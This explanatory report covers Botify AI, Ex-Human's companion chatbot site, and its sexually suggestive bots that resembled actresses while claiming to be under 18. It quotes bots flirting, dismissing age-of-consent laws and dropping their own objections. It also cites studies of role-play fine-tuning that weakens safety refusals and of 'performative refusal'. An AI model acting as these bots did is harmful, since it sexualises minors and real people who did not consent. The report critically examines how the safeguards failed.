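# Botify AI's sexually suggestive chatbots of young actresses and underage characters (2025)

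## How Botify AI worked and who ran it

Ex-Human, a small American startup, runs Botify AI, a website and mobile app where people chat with artificial characters. In late February 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that the site hosted and promoted sexually suggestive bots that resembled well-known actresses. The actresses were adults by then, but the bots' stated ages were under 18. The company removed the bots that the magazine had asked about and blamed a failure of moderation. James O'Donnell (2025), who wrote the story, told readers of his newsletter the following week that others remained.

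Botify offers companion chatbots, which are AI programs presented as a friend, partner or character to talk with. People use a general assistant such as ChatGPT mostly for tasks, but they use a companion chatbot for the conversation itself. Both run on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Botify had bigger rivals, such as Character.AI. According to NYU, Character.AI's users have made millions of bots, some of them imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists, and services of this sort are popular with preteens and teenagers. Botify was also not unusual in letting people talk to bots made by strangers. *Chai AI*, published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists public user-made bots and image generation among the features of another such app.

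### Making a character and talking to it

A character on Botify had a name, a picture, a description and a speaking style, and users could write their own. In its 2024 App Store listing, *Botify AI*, Ex-Human offered control over a character's appearance, mood, voice and biography, and a feature called text2avatar that, judging by its name, made a face from a written description. The company advertised characters "from real people to fictional favorites" and suggested that users prank their friends with "high-quality deep fakes". The listing was in the Games category, with a 17+ rating for what the store's standard wording called infrequent or mild sexual content.

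Users wrote Botify's characters, and the company had a creation filter, an automatic check meant to block forbidden characters when users tried to make them. Who made a character also matters legally. Section 230, a US law, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post, and a character on Botify combined a user's text with output from the company's own models.

Chatbot software usually puts a character's profile in front of the conversation as instructions and sends the whole text to a language model, which writes the next line in that character's voice. When the user answers, the software sends the profile again with the longer conversation. Botify likely worked in a similar way, but this is an inference, because Ex-Human told MIT Technology Review nothing about its models. The best evidence is the interface that Ex-Human licenses to other businesses, which API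 Evangelist's *Ex-Human chatbot API* outlines as it stood in 2026. The data passing through that interface include a character profile, a user profile, the messages, the name of a chat model and a group of image settings. According to a companion entry, API Evangelist's *Ex-Human*, customers can choose from roleplay and realistic-chat models with long-term memory. A description of a business product in 2026 is not proof of how a consumer site ran in early 2025, but the same company built both, and its founder has said that the business side grew out of the consumer side.

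The interface also has a "smart replies" function. When a reporter tried Ex-Human's AI girlfriend in 2024 for Platformer's *Inside Grindr's plan to squeeze its users*, the chat offered two ready-made follow-ups after the bot answered, which looks like this function in use. On an undated page of product features, Ex-Human wrote that its bots "proactively drive conversations", introducing new topics and guiding the discussion, especially in role-play. A chat could therefore reach a subject the user had not raised.

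This makes it harder to tell attacks from ordinary use, which is fairly easy with general assistants. Developers train safety rules into those assistants, and some users try jailbreaking, a recognisable attack in which they word a request so that the model ignores its rules. On a character site, however, writing instructions for the model is an ordinary feature, and describing a character as flirtatious is not an attack. Problems can also start long after a harmless-looking profile has passed a creation filter. Companies therefore add output moderation, which checks the messages and images that a bot produces during a conversation.

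### Pictures and the homepage

Botify's characters sent pictures as well as text. Artem Rodichev, Ex-Human's founder and chief executive, called these pictures contextual images in a 2024 Z Potentials interview, *Exclusive Interview with Ex-Human, Former Replika’s Head of AI Secures Investment*. He said that if a user was talking with an AI version of Elon Musk about settling Mars, the bot could send a selfie from Mars. On its feature page, Ex-Human said that the photos matched the conversation and kept the character's face the same from one picture to the next.

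How the text and image models worked together must again partly be inferred. The 2026 interface includes a data type for a message with an image prompt attached, and another part of the specification refers to an "identity image". Together these suggest that the conversation produces a written description of a scene, which an image model then draws using a stored picture of the character. A customer can turn images off, or have the bot send them when the user asks. When a site hosts a character based on a real person, the language model imitates the person's manner and the image model produces new pictures of their face, so a check on one model does not cover the other.

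Botify's homepage displayed featured characters to visitors. Some of the underage characters were among them, with millions of likes, according to AppleInsider's *AI startup suing Apple over alleged arbitrary enforcement of App Store rules*. A popularity ranking or an employee could have put them there. In either case, a character that one user had written reached many others because of how the company chose to run its homepage.

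### From Replika to Ex-Human

Rodichev had been building AI companions for years before Botify. He studied computer science and mathematics at Moscow State University, worked for about two years at the search company Yandex, and at the end of 2014 joined Luka, a startup with a chatbot that recommended restaurants. Luka changed direction after a friend named Roman died. The team trained a neural network on his conversations to imitate his personality and way of speaking, and found that people who had never met him had deeply emotional conversations with it. Rodichev told Z Potentials that he and his colleagues concluded that conversational AI should put emotional engagement ahead of completing tasks. By early 2017 Luka had turned to Replika, an AI friend that became one of the best-known companion chatbots. Rodichev was its head of AI and led ten engineers. He said it had 20 million users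 by the time he left.

Rodichev founded Ex-Human in 2021. He said that Replika had developed its core technology for a single product, and that he wanted to supply the same kind of technology to thousands of products. Justin Mateen, a co-founder of Tinder, was among the first investors. In 2023 the startup joined the first cohort of Speedrun, an accelerator run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and in May 2024 it raised a seed round of $3.2 million. Rodichev also named Soma Capital, TRAC, FinSight Ventures, Citta Capital and Baidu Ventures as backers. The Speedrun website lists the company with 20 employees in Boulder, Colorado, although the press usually calls it a San Francisco startup. By Rodichev's count it had more than a million characters, or over 50,000 per employee, which is too many for the staff to have reviewed by hand.

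Ex-Human had a second consumer app, Photify AI, which makes new pictures of a person from an uploaded selfie. The app has drawn complaints about images of real people made without their consent.

Ex-Human's most prominent business customer was the dating app Grindr. In December 2023 Grindr (2023) announced an exclusive partnership to build features on Ex-Human's models. The terms favoured Grindr, which would own any intellectual property created with its data and could acquire permanent rights to Ex-Human's model for use in its core product. Rodichev later described two features, an AI "wingman" that suggests improvements to a user's profile and a virtual boyfriend for practising dates. In 2024 Grindr employees told Platformer that the planned boyfriend bot would exchange sexual messages with paying users. They said that it had at times voiced racist opinions in internal testing, and that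 people on the project regarded this as normal for such an early stage.

By spring 2025, Grindr was running a new feature on Anthropic's Claude model through Amazon's cloud service, and Ex-Human had moved to a consulting role, according to Global Dating Insights' *Grindr partners with AWS Anthropic for AI matchmaking tool*. The Decoder attributes the change to better privacy controls on Amazon's platform. Neither outlet connects the change with the Botify story.

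### The data loop

Rodichev explained to Z Potentials how the consumer and business sides were meant to support each other. Ex-Human launched Botify first because it needed conversations to learn from. The company kept users' conversations with the characters, along with signs of which replies they liked or disliked, and used them for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change how it behaves. The improved model made the characters more engaging, so users stayed longer and produced more conversations for training. Ex-Human then licensed the improved models to businesses. Z Potentials' introduction to the interview mentioned more than 100 partner companies, while Rodichev spoke of a few major clients. He said that revenue, engagement and retention at one of them, the interactive story maker Mechat, had risen by more than 20 per cent. He described the product as an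 "anti-ChatGPT" that people would enjoy talking to.

Ex-Human had access to Botify users' chats and used them to build everything it sold, but it could not access the personal data of Grindr's users, which Grindr kept on its own infrastructure.

"User engagement is our most important metric," Rodichev said. He said the average user spent a little over 60 minutes a day with the bots, while active or paying users spent more than two hours and exchanged over 300 messages. He compared the 60 minutes with daily averages of 30 minutes for Instagram, 40 for YouTube and 50 for TikTok. Ex-Human's feature page lists a higher average for Botify, 90 minutes. All the Botify figures come from Ex-Human, which was seeking customers and preparing to raise more money. Rodichev also did not say which users his average covered. An average across everyone who opens the app on a given day can be far higher than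 one across everyone who has ever signed up.

He also reported a week-long A/B test, in which a company gives different groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. Several thousand people took part. Those whose characters ran on ChatGPT spent an average of 6 minutes a day talking to them, compared with 60 minutes for those whose characters ran on Ex-Human's own model, which Rodichev presented as a tenfold improvement.

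A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance in a group of that size, but its cause is unclear. The participants had come to the site for companions and role-play, so a chatbot that behaved like an office assistant was bound to disappoint them. A model that refuses romantic or sexual scenes would lose some of these users even if it conversed just as well, and the time they spent chatting can't show how much of the gap came from such refusals. Rodichev didn't name the version of ChatGPT and gave only averages, which a few very heavy users can raise considerably. Time spent is also a poor measure of whether people were better off. Elsewhere in the interview, he argued that companions ease loneliness and help users practise social skills, but this test measured neither.

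The test does show the direction in which the company was pushing its models. Training a model on whatever keeps people talking makes it produce more of the same, which on a companion site can include sexual role-play unless someone removes that material first. Rodichev said that Ex-Human trained on "high-quality, empathetic conversations", which implies some selection, but he did not explain how the company chose them.

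The company also had a financial reason to care about its heaviest users. In the 2024 listing, a monthly subscription cost $19.99, and other options ran up to $79.99. In a 2026 lawsuit against Apple, Ex-Human put Botify's revenue at about $330,000 a month and Photify's at roughly $100,000, according to 9to5Mac's *Developer behind controversial AI apps sues Apple over App Store takedowns* (2026). The complaint also lists 2.3 million Botify downloads, according to iClarified's *Apple Sued by AI Startup Over App Store Ban* (2026). At the 2024 monthly price, $330,000 equals about 16,500 subscriptions, or less than one for every hundred downloads. The actual purchases were surely more varied, but a fairly small group probably paid for most of the service, and Rodichev said paying users spent two hours a day on it.

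### Which models Botify used

Ex-Human built on existing models. Rodichev told Z Potentials that training a foundation model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company like his could instead fine-tune a free one on its own data. He mentioned Meta's Llama family for language and Flux, from the startup Black Forest Labs, for images. He called such models open-source, though "open-weight" is more exact, since the developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and alter the model. Rodichev liked this approach partly because he could switch models as better ones appeared, and he considered user data the main asset.

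These remarks are the closest thing to a public statement about which models Botify used. They make it likely that the characters of February 2025 ran on a fine-tuned open-weight model, quite possibly a version of Llama, and that their pictures were generated with something like Flux. But Rodichev was describing the company's general approach several months before the MIT Technology Review story, and he never said which model was used for which character. If the inference is right, no outside developer controlled access to the model the way OpenAI does when a company rents access to ChatGPT. Ex-Human could retrain the model as it liked, and its fine-tuning could have weakened or removed any safeguards Meta had trained into Llama.

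## What the February 2025 test found

In the last week of February 2025, O'Donnell talked with some of Botify's popular characters, asked how old they were and requested pictures from them. MIT Technology Review published his findings on 27 February as *An AI companion site is hosting sexually charged conversations with underage celebrity bots*. He described three bots in detail and mentioned others. The story is good evidence that the bots gave unacceptable replies, but he did not draw a sample of Botify's characters or calculate how often they gave such replies, so it is poor evidence of how common the problem was.

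### The three bots

The most prominent bot, which appeared on Botify's homepage and had 6 million likes, had the name and look of Wednesday Addams, the morbid schoolgirl played by Jenna Ortega, then 22, in the Netflix series *Wednesday*. When the reporter asked its age, the bot answered that it was in ninth grade, which in American schools means 14 or 15, and then sent a series of flirtatious messages. It repeatedly disparaged age-of-consent laws, calling them "arbitrary" and "meant to be broken", and continued the suggestive conversation without hesitation.

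The character was popular, with six million likes, but that figure is not a count of people. It far exceeds Botify's 2.3 million downloads. Some people used only the website, and one user may have been able to give several likes. A like also doesn't mean that the person had a suggestive conversation.

A bot named Hermione Granger, after the Harry Potter heroine, resembled Emma Watson, who played her in the films. It gave its age as 16, while Watson was 34. The bot at first responded favorably to the idea of dating an adult. When told this would be illegal, it replied that age-of-consent laws exist to protect young people. When the conversation moved to an imaginary date, the bot wrote that the age difference no longer mattered in make-believe.

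The third bot imitated the actress Millie Bobby Brown under her own name. Brown, who became famous as a child in *Stranger Things*, had just turned 21, but the bot gave its age as 17. At one point it held back, writing that it would want an emotional connection before anything intimate, not that it was too young. Suggestive messages soon followed. When the reporter asked about its age again, the bot dropped the role. It wrote that it was not really Brown, that she was only 17, and that it should not take part in adult role-play involving a minor. The magazine quoted no remark from this bot about age-of-consent laws.

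The wrong age, which made Brown a minor although she is an adult, may have come from the profile written by the user who made the character. Or the model may have supplied it unprompted, because language models learn from existing text and much of what journalists and fans have written about Brown dates from her teens. The story does not include the bot's profile, so the source of the error is unclear.

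### Objections that did not last

The objections from the Granger and Brown bots rule out one innocent explanation, that nothing in the model linked a character's age to a reason for stopping. The conversation also included the bot's stated age, and if Botify worked as chat software usually does, each new reply drew on that text.

Ex-Human's fine-tuning may have weakened proper safety training that the model once had, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Experiments show that fine-tuning can have this effect. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small Llama model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to play characters. The model's role-play score rose from 21.50 to 27.62, while its average safety score on three standard sets of harmful requests fell from 95.06 to 83.32 and its score for resisting jailbreaking fell from 78.80 to 73.26. The training weakened the model's refusals without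 eliminating them. Such a model would sometimes refuse a user's harmful requests and sometimes comply, which is roughly what happened on Botify.

But those benchmarks cover harmful requests in general, not long romantic conversations with a character who has given an age under 18. No one outside Ex-Human can compare its unnamed model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning, either.

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish personas created through a model's instructions from those created through fine-tuning. Either method can produce the same lines, so a transcript alone cannot show which one caused them. Deng and colleagues add that training a model for each persona takes too much data and computing power for sites where users make characters quickly. Botify's three bots therefore probably shared one model, which Ex-Human had fine-tuned for conversation in general,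 and differed mainly in their profiles.

If so, some of the difference between them may come from the bots imitating their characters accurately. Wednesday Addams scorns rules in the series, and Hermione Granger is famous for knowing them. A model that imitated both well would dismiss the law in one role and cite it in the other, with no safety rule involved in either reply. This explanation works less well for the Brown bot, which stepped outside its role and used the kind of language general assistants use to refuse requests. That message is the test's best evidence that some safety training had survived, but it is a single message, and a model can also learn such phrases from other chatbots' replies in its training text.

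The Granger bot's answers also followed the reporter's cues closely. It supported the date when he suggested one, opposed it after the word "illegal" came up, and supported it again when the date became imaginary. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found a similar tendency to go along with the user on Character.AI. In its tests of nine user personas across 25 scenarios, harm came mostly from supportive replies that mirrored the user, and seldom from hostile ones. Of the chatbot's supportive replies, 60.3 per cent were harmful when the persona had expressed a risky intention, and 34.6 per cent when it had expressed a harmful belief.

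General assistants that no companion company has altered can also be inconsistent. In *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, Lai (2025) gave four assistants 20 requests for romantic or sexual role-play, five at each of four levels of explicitness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, complied with some requests and refused others at the same level. Several of its replies contained a promise to keep things respectful, followed by sexual material, which Lai calls "performative refusal".

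The comparison with Botify is loose. Lai's requests involved an imaginary girlfriend, with no indication that she was a minor, and DeepSeek-V3 contradicted itself within one reply, while the Botify bots did so over several. The study is also small and somewhat inconsistent, describing DeepSeek-V3's answer to one request as a flat refusal in one passage and as a performative refusal in another. It still shows that a model can state a boundary without keeping to it, and that an outsider can't infer from that behavior what a company did in training.

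The cause made little difference to Botify users. The Granger bot's warning about the law did not end the conversation, and the character stayed on the site until a journalist asked about it.

### The photo button

The chat window for Wednesday Addams, like those for other Botify characters, had a button for requesting a "hot photo". The bot then sent suggestive AI-generated images that resembled the actress, sometimes in lingerie. Users could also ask for a picture of themselves with the character.

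The button was a large part of the reporter's case that none of this required jailbreaking. A company can fairly call a jailbreak an attack on its product, but the company behind Botify had supplied this request and written its label, and the user only had to press the button. The magazine concluded from the button and the conversations that suggestive content was part of the product's design.

This is the strongest evidence in the test because it depends least on how the reporter phrased his questions. The age-of-consent remarks are weaker because they came up in conversations where he had raised the subject, and someone who never mentioned the law might not have seen them. The pictures may also have depended partly on the chat, since Ex-Human advertised that its photos matched the conversation.

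The button shows that Ex-Human meant Botify's characters to send suggestive pictures, but not that the company wanted such pictures from characters under 18, which its rules prohibited. But if a site gives this kind of feature to its characters generally, any underage character the company fails to keep out will have it too, and the pictures will show a real woman's face.

Some later accounts have overstated the findings. AppleInsider, covering the 2026 lawsuit, wrote that the bots offered "sexually explicit content". The magazine's original report had called the images and messages suggestive and the conversations sexually charged. 9to5Mac, reporting on the same lawsuit, wrote of "sexually charged conversations" and made clear that 16 and 17 were the bots' ages, not the actresses'.

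### What the test could not measure

The reporter picked a few characters from more than a million, so the test cannot show what share were underage or how many of the underage characters would flirt. To estimate either figure, a researcher would need to draw characters at random, hold comparable conversations with each, and decide in advance what counts as a failure.

Others have since done parts of this on Character.AI. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* collected 1,586 pairs of messages and replies there, about seven for each combination of persona and scenario, and found that 35.7 per cent of the replies were harmful. Because the researchers chose the scenarios, that figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary chats, but another team could repeat the procedure and compare the results.

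ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American advocacy group for families, also tested Character.AI. It counted each harmful reply from a bot once, however many sentences the reply contained. With help from Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who studies children's use of media, the researchers sorted the replies into five categories, including grooming and sexual exploitation, and published full transcripts. MIT Technology Review printed selected messages, so its readers can't check how many harmless exchanges came between them or whether the user or the bot flirted first.

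A week of one person's chats may also differ a good deal from what regular users see. Deng and colleagues built their own companion site with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI, and 102 adults used it for seven days, producing 17,305 exchanges. When risky content appeared and how long it lasted varied more among participants with signs of depression, loneliness or social anxiety than among the others. A reporter looking for problems in a short test could find them sooner than most users would, or miss those that develop only over a long attachment.

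The test also looked at underage characters rather than underage users, so it did not establish how many minors used Botify or whether the site would have treated them differently.

None of this undermines the main finding. One clear case is enough to show that a site hosts something its own rules forbid, and the reporter had at least three. All three were featured characters, so visitors were much more likely to come across them than three characters drawn at random from a million. Ex-Human did not dispute the exchanges.

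### Removals and unanswered questions

The magazine asked Ex-Human about the characters before publishing the story. Botify then took down those bots, but many other underage bots resembling celebrities were still on the site when the story appeared. O'Donnell did not say how many there were.

Ex-Human could evidently remove a character within days once someone had pointed it out. Similar bots stayed up, which suggests that the company either acted only on the magazine's examples or looked for others and missed many. After the removals, nobody could repeat the test on the same three bots, and the published quotations became outsiders' main record of what those bots had written.

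Most of the others the magazine contacted did not respond, including representatives of Ortega, Watson, Brown, *Wednesday* and the Harry Potter series. The magazine also emailed Andreessen Horowitz, which had backed Ex-Human, describing the conversations and asking whether chatbots should flirt with users while playing minors. The firm did not reply.

Grindr did not answer questions about what it knew of the underage bots, though its silence is not evidence that it knew anything. The questions were reasonable because Ex-Human used Botify conversations to train the models it licensed. It is still unknown whether those conversations included chats with underage characters.

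## Which safeguards failed, and the company's explanation

Rodichev told the magazine that Botify's moderation had failed to filter out inappropriate content. He said the company had filters meant to stop users creating characters under 18, and that users could report any that got through. He argued that live AI output is harder to moderate, particularly for a young company with few resources, and that the whole industry has this problem. He also promised more explicit guidelines.

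Ex-Human had several chances to stop a character like Wednesday Addams. It wrote the site's rules, ran the creation filter, controlled the homepage and received users' reports. It could also check the text and pictures in conversations. Rodichev's statement did not explain why each of these failed, so most explanations are inferences from how the bot behaved.

### Rules about age but not consent

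Ex-Human prohibited underage characters, and the Wednesday Addams bot broke that rule by saying it was in ninth grade. But the company apparently had no rule against suggestive chat with bots of real celebrities, so a bot with an adult age was allowed even without the actress's consent. Millie Bobby Brown was 21, so a bot that gave her correct age and sent the same messages would apparently have complied.

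This gap made the Wednesday Addams bot harder to judge. A moderator could have taken its picture to show either Ortega, who was 22, or the schoolgirl she played. A rule requiring consent would have excluded the bot in both cases.

Some other services have such a rule. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* prohibits bots that are minors or appear to be, whether through names, biographies, pictures, prompts or behaviour. It also prohibits impersonating real people without their express consent. JanitorAI's *Characters & Personas* bans underage personas "under all circumstances". JanitorAI permits bots of widely recognised celebrities but protects private individuals, influencers and streamers, so there too a famous actress has less protection than a little-known streamer.

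It is unclear whether Ex-Human ever added the promised guidelines to its terms. In January 2026 its App Store description linked to the same terms page as in 2024, although the company could have rewritten the page without changing its address. The description no longer mentioned deepfake pranks, and users now created an "AI character" instead of a "digital human", but the app still offered chats with "real people". In October 2025, eight months after the story, the Android description still promoted the combination of features that had caused the trouble, inviting users to chat with celebrities and with heroes from films and books, and advertising bots that could send photos.

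### What the creation filter had to work with

The profile that reached the creation filter contained a famous name and a picture of a famous actress, and perhaps an age.

The simplest filters search text for forbidden words. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues confirmed in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) that Character.AI uses a basic keyword filter to keep slurs and profanity out of its bots' profiles, but they still came across a public bot whose creator had described it as a "pedophile". A smaller company's filter could plausibly miss a stated age in the same way.

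For Wednesday Addams, though, the filter may have had no age to detect, since the model could have generated "ninth grade" itself, just as it may have generated the Brown bot's age. The filter could then have worked as intended and still let the character through. The character may also have been created before the filter was introduced. A check that runs only at creation misses existing characters unless the company applies it to them later.

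Checking names would have been more reliable. A list of well-known fictional schoolchildren would surely include Wednesday Addams and Hermione Granger, and would not depend on users being honest about age. Character.AI has shown that a company can find such characters in bulk. It mass-deleted bots based on Warner Bros. Discovery properties, including popular *Harry Potter* and *Game of Thrones* characters, according to Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*. Character.AI said that it acts quickly on reported characters that violate copyright law or its policies. This kind of removal may happen first because copyright owners have lawyers and a list of names.

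A list cannot cover every character, since most are not famous and some creators hide a character's age. But the bots in the February test were among the most recognisable on the site.

### Checks during the conversation

Output moderation had much better evidence to act on than the creation filter did. When the reporter asked the Wednesday Addams bot its age, it gave an age under 18. The text of the conversation then included flirtatious messages and several remarks against age-of-consent laws.

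A system that checks messages one at a time could miss a character who says "I'm in ninth grade" in one message and flirts in another. The first is ordinary in a school story and the second is ordinary on a site for adults, so a check would have to consider them together to find the problem. Botify may have examined messages separately, looked only for explicit language, or had no working check on its characters' text. The published messages are consistent with all three explanations.

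A better design would keep a record of each character's age. Once a bot said it was under 18, the software could mark the character, block romantic replies in every later conversation and send the profile to an employee. This would sometimes wrongly suspend adult characters, because language models make mistakes about age, as the Brown bot did, but suspending a few of them for a day would do little harm on a site with a million characters.

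Companies also have a commercial reason to keep such checks loose. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts from communities of Character.AI users. Some users complained that the bots escalated sexual or violent scenes inappropriately, and many others complained that the scenes did not go far enough. Ex-Human's chief metric was engagement, and each blocked reply risked lowering it.

Pictures needed a separate check, either on the written request to the image model or on the finished picture. Checking the finished picture is a weak safeguard for a character like this one, because software could judge the picture accurately and still miss that the character was a schoolgirl. The pictures resembled an adult actress, so software that estimates age from a face might well have judged them to show an adult. Software that looks for nudity might have allowed lingerie.

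The image system therefore needed to get the character's age from somewhere else. Ex-Human could then have removed the "hot photo" button from every character under 18 without anyone having to judge individual pictures. It could also have refused to generate suggestive pictures of any recognisable real person, but this would have conflicted with how it advertised the app.

The written requests can also be revealing. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, investigated a different site that offered chatbot characters for sexual scenarios with children. The charity reported in *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* that its analysts acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images from that site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. Metadata confirmed that someone had used explicit instructions to create the images. That material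 was criminal and far worse than anything the magazine described on Botify, but a company that stores the instructions sent to its image model has the same kind of evidence before the model generates an image.

### The homepage and user reports

The Wednesday Addams bot was easiest to catch on the homepage, where anyone at Ex-Human who opened the site could have seen it. An employee didn't need to analyse live conversations, only to recognise the character and remember that she is at school.

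Botify AI is a small startup with a very large catalogue, so it is more likely that a popularity ranking put these chatbots on its homepage than that an employee chose them. If so, the company let the ranking fill the homepage without reviewing the results.

Reviewing popular characters also uses moderators' time efficiently, because a few characters receive most of the attention. Kieserman and colleagues compared the 1,468 most popular English-language bots they found on Character.AI with 1,000 drawn at random. The median popular bot had exchanged about 28.8 million messages with users, compared with 796 for the median random bot. At five minutes per bot, one person could review all the popular ones in about three working weeks. Botify was smaller, so a similar review there would probably have taken less time.

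User reports are a weaker protection. Rodichev said that users could report bots that had got past the filters, but he did not tell the magazine whether anyone had reported Wednesday Addams. People who seek out a flirtatious character are unlikely to report it. A user who did object might have assumed that the company approved of a character on its own homepage.

Kieserman and colleagues told Character.AI about the bot they had found, but it was still available several months later. Botify responded better to a report from a journalist.

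### How well the explanation holds up

Rodichev plainly acknowledged that moderation had failed. That failure explains how the character got onto the site and why nothing interrupted the conversation, but it doesn't explain the character's place on the homepage or the button for suggestive photos, because Ex-Human built both.

His point about live output has merit. A social network can check a post once and then show it to everyone, but a companion chatbot writes new text for each user, and the conversation can change direction after hundreds of harmless messages. The check also has to finish before the user loses patience. But the profile, the homepage and the photo button did not change with each message, so Ex-Human could have examined them at any time.

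Ex-Human was too small to review its whole catalogue by hand. Even at one minute per character, a single full-time employee would need about eight years to read a million profiles.

A hypothetical calculation helps in judging this defence. If 1 per cent of a million characters, or 10,000, were underage, a filter that caught 99 per cent of them would leave 100. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside Ex-Human knows the real ones, but they show that a very good filter can still leave enough characters for a reporter to find. The result depends heavily on the share of characters that are underage. If it were 20 per cent, the same filter would leave 2,000.

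The calculation does not account for the underage characters on the homepage. If the homepage showed 100 characters picked at random from the million, and only 100 underage characters remained on the whole site, the chance of even one appearing there would be about 1 per cent. The reporter found three. Either the filter was much less than 99 per cent effective, or the site's method of choosing featured characters favoured the ones the filter had missed. The second is quite plausible, because famous young characters attract clicks. In both cases, an employee could have read through the 100 names in a few minutes.

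Automation would have helped with the rest of the catalogue. The reporter found the problem by asking bots how old they were, and a short program could have asked every character the same question. Asking a million characters would take a million replies from the model. By Rodichev's figures, paying users each exchanged more than 300 messages a day, so that is roughly the daily traffic of 3,300 of them. If the company could afford to serve those users, it could probably have afforded to run the test every few months. Some answers would be wrong, but employees could have started by reviewing the most popular characters that gave an age under 18.

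### Whether the whole industry has the problem

Rodichev's last claim is partly right, but the evidence for it covers several problems that are easy to confuse. A bot can portray a minor without saying anything sexual, as most bots of fictional schoolchildren presumably do, and a bot portraying an adult can talk sexually to a user who is a minor. The Botify bots portrayed minors and were sexually suggestive towards an adult.

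The closest comparison is *Character Flaws* (López G., Siegel and McAweeney, 2025), a report for the research company Graphika that appeared a week after the magazine's story. It covers a search of five prominent services for harmful characters that were active on 31 January 2025. Botify was not among them. Graphika found over 100 sexualised personas of minors or scenarios involving them on Character.AI, SpicyChat, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI together. On the fifth service, Chub AI, it found 7,140 bots labelled as sexualised female minors and around 4,000 labelled as underage and capable of sexual scenarios. The characters in the report included a 14-year-old Hermione Granger and a teenage Jenna Ortega, so two of the magazine's three subjects had counterparts on other services.

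These numbers support Rodichev's explanation in one respect, since every service in the search had such characters. But Chub AI had about a hundred times as many as the other four combined, which is hard to explain by a technical problem they all share. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers used search terms and creators on Chub AI label their characters openly, which makes them easier to count. Chub AI also works mainly as a library of character profiles, some of which users download and run elsewhere. Graphika counted the bots by what their creators said they were for, and did not chat with any of them to check what they wrote.

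Written rules do not reliably prevent such chatbots either. Graphika found a sexualised scenario involving minors on JanitorAI that had 4.5 million chats. JanitorAI's help pages now ban such personas outright, but Graphika may have searched before the current wording was in place.

In September 2025, ParentsTogether Action and another advocacy group, Heat Initiative, studied how Character.AI's bots treated supposed minors, a different problem from bots that portray minors. Adult researchers using accounts registered to children aged 13 to 17 spent 50 hours talking with 50 bots. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes, and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Futurism noted that many of the bots were modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. The results are serious evidence about how Character.AI treated teenagers, but they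 don't show how many of its characters were underage or, since the researchers chose the bots, how often harm occurs in an average conversation.

A lack of resources can't fully explain failures of this kind, because Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, had them too. The Wall Street Journal found that AI companions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp would have sexual conversations with minors, and that some could use celebrities' voices, according to Gizmodo's *Meta’s AI Chatbots Can Have Sexual Conversations with Underage Users*. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's platforms also hosted flirtatious bots of Taylor Swift and other stars who had not given permission. Users had made many of them, but a Meta employee had made at least three. There were also bots of child actors, and one produced a picture of a 16-year-old that Meta said its tools should not have made. Meta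 blamed a failure to enforce its own policies, much as Ex-Human had.

In a 2026 study, Kieserman and colleagues collected the profiles of 5.76 million Character.AI bots and closely analysed 2,468 of them, some popular and some chosen at random. A character aged 13 to 17 appeared in 21 per cent of the popular profiles and 28 per cent of the random ones. These percentages apparently count only profiles that stated an age. If Botify's catalogue was at all similar, its filter had far more to catch than the 1 per cent in the calculation above.

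Those percentages don't measure sexual content. Many stories about teenagers take place at school or in a fantasy world, and *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) described the significant majority of the site as relatively benign fan fiction. Both studies examined how people had written their bots, not what the bots said in conversation. Removing every teenage character would delete a lot of harmless fiction, which is a real difficulty for Character.AI. Botify had already banned all underage characters, so it did not have to distinguish harmless ones from harmful ones.

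*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with characters from 25 November 2025, but that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Such a ban protects teenagers if it works, but it would not have affected the Botify bots, because adults could still have chatted with these popular characters.

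## What app stores, model licences and the law could do

Ex-Human could have fixed most of these failures itself. When a company doesn't, pressure has to come from the developers whose models it builds on, the stores that distribute its apps, or the law. In Botify's case, only Apple's app store is known to have taken action, and Apple did not mention the bots when it gave its reason.

### Model licences

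In its original story, MIT Technology Review judged that the bots' conduct appeared to violate most major model developers' policies, and compared it with three of them. Meta's policy for Llama 3 forbids exploiting or harming children, including by creating exploitative content about them. OpenAI bars its models from producing or justifying sexual content about minors, even in fiction. Google forbids content related to child sexual abuse or made for sexual gratification.

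OpenAI's rule fits the conduct most closely. It covers fiction, so a company could not defend its Wednesday Addams bot by saying the character is fictional. It also covers justification, which fairly describes the bot's remarks about age-of-consent laws. Meta's wording leaves more room to dispute whether a flirtatious fictional schoolgirl counts as exploitative content. Google's second rule might cover the "hot photo" button whatever the character's age.

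But a developer's policy on its models binds only the companies that use them, and Ex-Human did not tell the magazine which models it used. If they were open-weight, as Rodichev's remarks suggest, the developers would not have seen any of the conversations.

Meta's Llama 3 licence partly addresses this problem. A company that offers a product using the model must display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". If it breaks the terms, Meta can end its licence, and the company must then delete the model. But if a company leaves the notice out, outsiders can't easily tell that it uses Llama 3, especially after fine-tuning has changed how the model writes. Meta would probably have to sue Ex-Human and obtain its records just to learn whether the licence applied.

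Some licences also have no content rules to enforce. Black Forest Labs released one version of its Flux image model, Flux.1 schnell, under Apache 2.0, a software licence that does not restrict what people make. If Botify's pictures came from that version, their content did not break the licence.

The authorities have so far taken action against the businesses that use altered models. The San Francisco City Attorney (2024) filed a complaint against the operators of "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, and described in it how people had adapted open-source image models to make sexual images of identifiable women and girls. The operators are easier to find than licence breaches because they run public websites and take payments.

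### Apple removes both apps

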